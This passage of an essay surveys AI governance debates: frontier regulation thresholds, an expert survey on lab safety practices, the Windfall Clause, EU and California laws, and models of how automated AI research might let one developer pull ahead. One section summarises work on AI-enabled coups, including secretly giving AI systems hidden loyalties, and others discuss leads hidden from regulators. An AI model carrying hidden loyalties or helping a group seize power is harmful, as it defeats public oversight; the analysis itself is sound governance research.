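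Anderljung and colleagues considered covering models above a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, which would have cost about $100 million or more. A developer about to train such a model would be covered regardless of how many others were doing the same. Some contributors preferred to cover any project that pushes at the frontier of AI capabilities. Under that definition, a developer that moved far ahead might be the only one covered.

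Another suggested standard would have developers avoid large jumps in capability, for instance by limiting each new model to some multiple of the computing power used for the largest model already known to be safe. If everyone obeyed, progress would be more gradual. The limit would also narrow leads, since it would hold back the leading developer while followers could move straight up to the latest safe model. In the 2018 debate, Christiano had predicted that progress would be continuous, but under this proposal regulators may have to enforce that.

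### What experts wanted from the labs

Shortly before, two of the same researchers and five colleagues had surveyed experts on what the leading laboratories should do (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society to respond between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 did. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as examples of "AGI labs", so they assumed that several companies belonged in the category.

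Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and an average of 85.2% of respondents agreed at least somewhat with each statement. Support reached 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous abilities, having outsiders audit models, restricting unsafe uses, and hiring people to attack a model in search of weaknesses. Respondents from the laboratories agreed more on average (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or universities (1.16).

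Two of the least popular practices involved dealings between competitors. Notifying other labs scored only 0.4 and was the only practice without majority support, while letting other labs scrutinise a company's models scored 0.7. Avoiding jumps in capability scored 0.6, and 16.2% of those who answered disagreed with it, the highest share for any statement. These experts wanted each lab to behave well, but were less sure that labs should supervise one another or hold back their best models.

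Schuett and colleagues chose their respondents for their expertise in AI safety and governance, so the high agreement does not show what AI researchers in general thought. They also asked respondents what labs *should* do, not how many labs would stay close to the front. They hoped that good practice at individual companies would develop into standards, which governments would later write into law.

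### Planning for one company with most of the profits

Governance researchers also continued to plan for extreme concentration. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could explain them. Dafoe, Leung and Garfinkel were among the six contributors. O'Keefe and Leung later helped lead the work on *Frontier AI Regulation*, so the same people worked on both a concentrated future and one with many developers.

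What a company owes depends on its profits as a share of world output. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its band:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of those profits owed |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of that profit.

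Any number of companies can sign, and O'Keefe and colleagues wanted those that signed to stay competitive with those that didn't. But the formula raises far more money when profits are concentrated. If five companies made $1 trillion each in the same year, each would owe $7.32 billion. Together they would pay $36.6 billion, less than a thirteenth of what a single company would owe on the same total. O'Keefe and colleagues were worried about windfall profits going to "a very small number of actors".

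A company with a 1% chance of such profits gives up little by signing today, but it would have much more to lose once it was close to success. The clause's weakness is enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that the clause alone probably could not deal with a company that deliberately broke its commitments. A company with a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense could ignore any court, so the clause suits a winner that is enormously rich but still subject to the law.

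The idea of sharing profits remained in use after attention turned to regulation. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents it as a possible answer to the concern that taxes might be inadequate for dealing with monopoly profits at major AI laboratories. But sharing profits does not settle who makes the decisions. Dafoe had compared sharing control of a superintelligence to writing a constitution, and *Frontier AI Regulation* does not attempt that task. Its proposals would give governments more power over developers, and it warns that officials could abuse that power. Proposals about superintelligence and state power returned in 2025.

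Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, suggests how open the field still was. Maas treated who would first deploy advanced AI as a question for further research. He listed superintelligence and Drexler's comprehensive AI services among a dozen ways people had described advanced AI. The policies he covered ranged from licences and safety practices at individual laboratories to pauses in development and new international research hubs. Some of these policies assume several developers, while an international hub could concentrate development in one place.

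Maas's review supports the claim that research on a single powerful system continued, but not any estimate of that research's share of the work. Maas organised the review by type of question, not by the expected number of winners, and estimated that it covered at most about 70% of the work on many topics.

### Did the takeoff arguments lead to these proposals?

If the arguments for gradual progress and AI services had persuaded researchers to write rules for many developers, one might expect those researchers to cite them. Askell and colleagues cited Christiano's essay, the AI Impacts page and Dafoe's 2018 agenda, but not Drexler. O'Keefe and colleagues cited Bostrom's book and Dafoe's agenda, but neither Christiano's essay nor AI Impacts.

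Anderljung and colleagues listed 286 works in the most important of these proposals. The list does not include Christiano's essay on takeoff, Grace's or AI Impacts' work on sudden progress, Drexler's report or Bostrom's book. The only work by Christiano on the list is technical research on making AI systems safe.

The contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* knew of this literature. Drexler had thanked Brundage, Leung, Dafoe and Garfinkel in his 2019 report. Brundage and Leung contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Dafoe and Garfinkel gave feedback on it. The contributors were also willing to cite informal writing, as they did with a forum post about a strange word that made GPT-3 malfunction. They may have left out takeoff because officials would find it speculative, or because they thought it obvious that there were several leading companies. The missing citation is consistent with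 either explanation, and the literature could also have influenced them without their remembering where they met its ideas.

The argument itself is better evidence, because none of the three regulatory problems requires gradual progress, and the unexpected capabilities problem depends partly on sudden improvement. Someone who expects one company to leap ahead can support the same rules, because if nobody knows which company it will be, the rules have to cover every plausible candidate before the leap. Askell and colleagues had made a similar point about safety measures before release.

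Slow takeoff may have mattered in a different way, because it would give regulators time to agree on standards, hire experts and pass laws. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that this would be slow. Anyone who expected AI to go from human level to overwhelming power in a few days, with little warning, would have had less reason to spend years building a regulatory system. The proposal therefore fits best with a future in which institutions have time to act, even if one developer eventually wins.

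Researchers probably expected rules to apply to more than one company mainly because several were clearly competing by 2023. DeepMind had matched GPT-3 within months, and Schuett and colleagues could name five relevant companies without relying on any theory of takeoff.

Rules refer to "frontier AI developers" in the plural largely out of legal habit. Governments license drug makers, banks and airlines as classes, even when one firm dominates a market. A rule for anyone who trains a model above a certain size still works if only one company does so, and it doesn't need rewriting when another catches up. The plural is therefore weak evidence that whoever wrote the rule expected many developers to last.

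Political demand best explains the timing. Christiano and Grace had published their arguments five years earlier, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in November 2022. In the first half of 2023, the White House was expressing concern about AI, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and the British government had published plans for regulation. Officials wanted measures they could adopt soon, such as safety tests and reporting duties, and a forecast of world output could not supply them.

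### Laws for a class of developers

Researchers soon discussed these proposals alongside official rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites *Frontier AI Regulation* for an overview of possible requirements on frontier developers. It also cites the EU's AI Act and a US executive order from October 2023. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure Anderljung and colleagues had considered. The match suggests a shared approach but does not show who influenced whom. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

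The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Every company that puts such a model on the European market must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

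California passed a narrower law in September 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. All of them must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

Both laws would still apply if one developer moved far ahead, but neither has a special procedure for this. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with a large enough lead might leave the European market instead. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company subject to the strictest duties, and its law creates no licence that the state could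 revoke.

The laws also differ over models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market and largely leaves these out. California requires its largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a company kept its best model to itself and used it to build a better one, California might receive a summary of the risks, but this law would not let the state order the company to stop.

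## Whether automated AI research could let one developer pull away

Rules for a whole class of developers make the most sense while the class has several members. Automated AI research is the main reason to think one developer might leave the others behind. If a company's AI systems can do the work of its researchers, better systems will do better research, which will produce still better systems. A company that started this loop a few months before its rivals could end up years ahead. Drexler also expected AI to take over AI research, and thought that AI capabilities could end up widespread or that one group could end up far ahead.

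Automated AI research is a hard case for anyone who expects gradual progress to lead to many developers. When AI systems help build their successors, each may be only slightly better than the last, so progress can stay continuous even as one developer pulls away.

### How long takeoff lasts when AI helps

In 2023 Tom Davidson wrote a report for Open Philanthropy that modelled takeoff speed quantitatively. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year, whether or not they do. Davidson's takeoff therefore ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. It is also defined by what AI could do, unlike Christiano's test, which is based on what the world economy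 produces.

The central quantity in the model is *effective compute*, which is the computing power that goes into the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a developer train the same system with half the computing power, effective compute doubles. Davidson's best guess was that AI capable of all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI capable of 20% of them. He thought that anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. Takeoff lasts as long as developers need to cross this gap:

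| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, with people doing all the research | 8 years |
| More detailed model, with people doing all the research | 12 years |
| The same model, with AI automating more and more tasks | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with different inputs | 3 years |

In the detailed model, help from AI cuts the time by more than half. The median is even lower, partly because Davidson allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

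He then adjusted the results for things the model left out, such as sudden jumps and delays in putting new systems to use. These were his own estimates, which he said were still changing a great deal:

| Chance that takeoff is shorter than this | All cognitive tasks | Tasks in AI software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
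| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

Takeoff looks slower in the last column because the measurement starts earlier. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, it may already be doing most AI research.

Davidson expected AI to go from matching human professionals at everything to far surpassing them in less than a year. The first systems to match professionals could multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year. By Bostrom's definition, a takeoff lasting several months is moderate, and it could end with one winner or many.

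The model can't show whether one developer would pull away, because it tracks only the largest training run in the world, whoever carries it out, and doesn't include a second-placed developer. Bostrom compares the length of takeoff with the gap between rivals, and the model covers only the length of takeoff. Still, a one in ten chance of a takeoff shorter than about four months matters, because even in a close race DeepMind took seven months to match OpenAI's GPT-3.

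One of the ways Davidson's model produces a takeoff of less than a year also favours concentration. If the gap is small, a developer can cross much of it by putting a far larger fraction of the world's chips into one training run. Few companies or governments could afford to do that, and they couldn't all do it at once.

### When the loop speeds up

AI can help improve AI without progress accelerating, because good ideas usually become harder to find. Researchers therefore try to estimate the *returns to research*, usually written *r*. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain that *r* is 1 if doubling the research input doubles the efficiency with which algorithms use computing power, and 2 if it quadruples that efficiency.

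Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, progress then accelerates without limit if *r* is above 1, and otherwise it does not. The next table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took eight months and if twice as many AI researchers worked twice as fast:

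| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 64 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 7.1 months | 6.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 5.7 months | 4 months | 2.8 months |

If *r* stayed at 2, efficiency would become infinite after about 27 months. This is impossible, like the end of Bostrom's curve, so a realistic model needs a limit on efficiency.

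Human population growth once worked in a similar way, because more people could farm more land and had more ideas about how to farm it. According to Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, the population took 660 years to grow from 400 million to 800 million. The next doubling took 140 years, and the one after that took 60. The acceleration has since stopped, mainly because people have fewer children, so this kind of feedback loop can end even after speeding up growth for centuries.

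Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that *r* could plausibly be high enough for better software to accelerate progress on its own, without more chips. This matters for the number of developers because such growth could happen inside one company's data centres, whereas growth that depended on new chip factories would involve suppliers in several countries, and rivals would see the factories being built.

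Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how far this could go. They start with a company whose AI can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips, and never pauses to check that the work is safe. The outcome then depends mostly on three numbers, all of them very uncertain:

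- how much faster software progress becomes at the start (between 2 and 32 times its pace in 2020–2024, with a median of 8)
- the value of *r* (between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2)
- how much room for improvement is left (between 6 and 16 years of AI progress at recent rates)

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that the company would make more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. They counted progress from all sources and assumed that only half of it had come from software, so three years of progress means six years of software progress. For comparison, OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach its reasoning model o3.

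They called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and said they had little faith in the exact numbers. Their median for *r* is only just above the threshold, so with a small error the true value could be below it, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. But a company could gain a lot even if progress slowed down. Suppose that *r* is 0.8 and research begins at eight times its old pace. Under the same assumption as in the table, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before, and after 12 doublings the pace is back to its old level. By then the software is about 4,000 times as efficient as at the start.

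### What a rival could do about it

Davidson and Houlden modelled one company, but their model can easily include a rival that reaches full automation six months later. At their median speed-up, with no further acceleration, the leader makes four years of software progress in those six months, equal to two years of AI progress from all sources. By then the rival has only reached the leader's starting point, even though it is just six months behind on the calendar.

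A limit on how much AI software can improve would help a rival narrow the gap. As the leader approaches the limit, each improvement becomes harder to find, while the rival is still making the easier ones. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to gain something more lasting, such as factories, weapons or control of a government, before the rival caught up.

The leader might also have trouble speeding up every part of the loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to be better at some parts of AI research than others, which could cause a burst of growth that soon ends. Suppose two steps in training each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step comes to need no computing power, the other still uses as much as before, so overall efficiency only doubles.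 Such a burst could put one company ahead for a while without starting an explosion.

Research also needs chips for experiments. If thousands of AI researchers have to queue for computing time, making them cleverer may not speed up research much. It is unclear from the evidence how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Some algorithms may also work well only in very large training runs, so a company could discover better methods and still have to wait for the hardware to use them. These constraints favour whoever has the most computing power, which may not be the company that automated first.

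Copying the results of experiments takes less computing than running them. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on the final training runs for its products and the rest on experiments. A follower that knows which experiments succeeded can skip many of the failures. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and released it about four months after OpenAI first released o1. Kokotajlo doubts that copying would speed up as much as research would if research were automated. A four-month delay would be much more serious if the leader's research were eight times as fast as before.

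The leader would have to choose between keeping its best system private and selling it. Selling brings in money for more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as another feedback loop, and one that already operates. But it also lets customers and rivals learn from the system. Davidson thought that laboratories might prefer to use their best AI to build better AI if they expected this to speed up their own research. A company that can raise enough from investors has less need to sell, and investors already fund most of the laboratories' spending.

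### Planning for one dominant actor

Several works from 2025 treated a single dominant company, faction or country as a serious possibility. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They thought societies would need to do more than make AI systems safe, because they would also face new weapons, extreme concentrations of power, and decisions about space and digital minds that might be hard to reverse. They recommended starting on some of these problems early, especially by preventing anyone from gaining power that others could not later take back. They proposed this in addition to the field's existing work and did not argue that there would be only one developer.

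In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treated the danger as a problem of deterrence between countries. They proposed that a country making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for instance with cyberattacks. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also wanted governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen their own chip industries. Their plan requires several powerful countries but not several comparable developers, because a country with much weaker AI could still deter the leader if it could damage the leader's data centres.

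*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a small group, such as the executives of a leading laboratory or a head of state and their allies, could use AI to seize power. Coups have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI systems could do their jobs. The group might secretly make the systems loyal to itself, or have sole access to the most powerful ones. The paper's recommendations include rules that stop AI from assisting a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems. Sharing access could spread power even if only one developer remained. A rule requiring each of five competing laboratories to test its models for the ability to make weapons would do little to prevent a coup.

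Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* describes how a country could come to dominate through economic growth, without a war or a coup. The country would first need more than half of world output. The United States has only about a quarter, but Davidson noted that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculated that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

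Davidson considered the objection that no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines. He thought a country might accept even a threefold fall in output if its economy could then double every year, and that it could avoid most of the loss by cutting its ties gradually. Another objection is that allies who leave everyone else behind might later do the same to each other. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson answered that a shared ideology might hold such a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to prevent a split.

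Davidson was writing mainly about countries, but the number of AI companies also affects this forecast. He imagined American AI telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several American companies compete for the work, the Germans may keep most of the profit, and the robots will be in Germany. A single American company, however, can charge monopoly prices. Competition between developers in one country could therefore stop that country from dominating the others.

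Davidson thought a single company was less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still found the idea "strikingly plausible". In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma of the policy institute RAND modelled how an early lead in artificial general intelligence might turn into economic dominance.

None of these works gives a reason to abandon rules designed for several developers. Such rules could slow the approach to full automation and help governments learn which developers are close to it. But they would not stop a project that a government had already decided to back, and the proposals about deterrence and coups largely address that case.

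### What the companies report

By 2026 the largest laboratories were publishing figures on how much AI contributed to their own research. Nearly all of them are self-reported, and the companies chose what to measure. In April, researchers at Anthropic estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, according to the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic compared the model with human researchers at making decisions about AI research, the model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The company said each engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

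OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This does not mean that research became 100 times faster, and the share may have started very small. Lines of code are also a poor measure of discovery, since an AI can produce a lot of code that a careful engineer would not have needed.

Other evidence also suggests gains, but smaller ones. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported that AI had made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. These were also their own estimates. An earlier METR study found that AI from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down.

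Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these in September 2026 to estimate whether AI progress was already self-sustaining. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI test results into one scale. They estimated that developers have needed algorithms about 15% more efficient to gain one more point, and that efficiency has grown at about the same rate as research effort. If nothing else increases, each point gained must therefore make research at least 15% more productive to produce the next one.

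Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. They would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold. The fourfold figure comes from staff describing a different model, Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues thought it was very likely too high. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but was probably getting stronger.

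Their conclusion is reasonable, though it depends heavily on the inputs. They assumed, based on research published in 2024, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They also list a more recent estimate of ten times a year, which covers every stage of development. Using that estimate without changing anything else lowers the threshold to about 7%, and Anthropic's figure is then high enough to pass it. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. METR's survey gives only 2% to 4% per point, which is below the threshold in either case. An average over more than a year could also hide a recent rise.

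The loop might also speed up progress in some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues thought it more likely to do so in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A company could then move far ahead at improving its own algorithms while its products were only slightly better than everyone else's. That would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage, unless the skill spread to other fields or the company's AI also improved quickly at cyberattacks.

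Forecasts of when the loop will be complete vary widely. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two predictions concern different events, and Clark has both better information and a reason to sound confident because his company is trying to build such a system.

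### Leads that outsiders can't see

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported a sharp rise in automated research in the first half of 2026. If they reach full automation at about the same time, the feedback loop will let both pull away from everyone else, and the frontier could shrink to two or three companies rather than one. But Cunningham and colleagues warned that small differences in technical skill between developers could grow into large differences in power once progress accelerates.

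Past delays between developers are only a rough guide to the delays we would see once AI research is automated. DeepSeek matched American techniques within months, but people were doing most of the research on both sides. It might do so again if it also had automated researchers and enough chips, while a developer without them would still be copying at the speed of human researchers.

Public rankings compare only models that companies have released, so two companies could appear level while one is already far ahead. A developer can use a better model internally for months before selling it, and the faster its research goes, the more progress the rankings miss in that time. If research ran at eight times the old pace, keeping a model private for three months would hide what used to be two years of software progress.

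California requires the largest developers to submit summaries of internal risks, but these need not reveal how quickly a company's research is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues asked companies to publish figures that would show this, including what share of technical advances AI had produced and how much they spent on human researchers, experiments and AI for research. They found no data on spending on AI for research, which would be one of the first figures to rise if a company began to automate its research.
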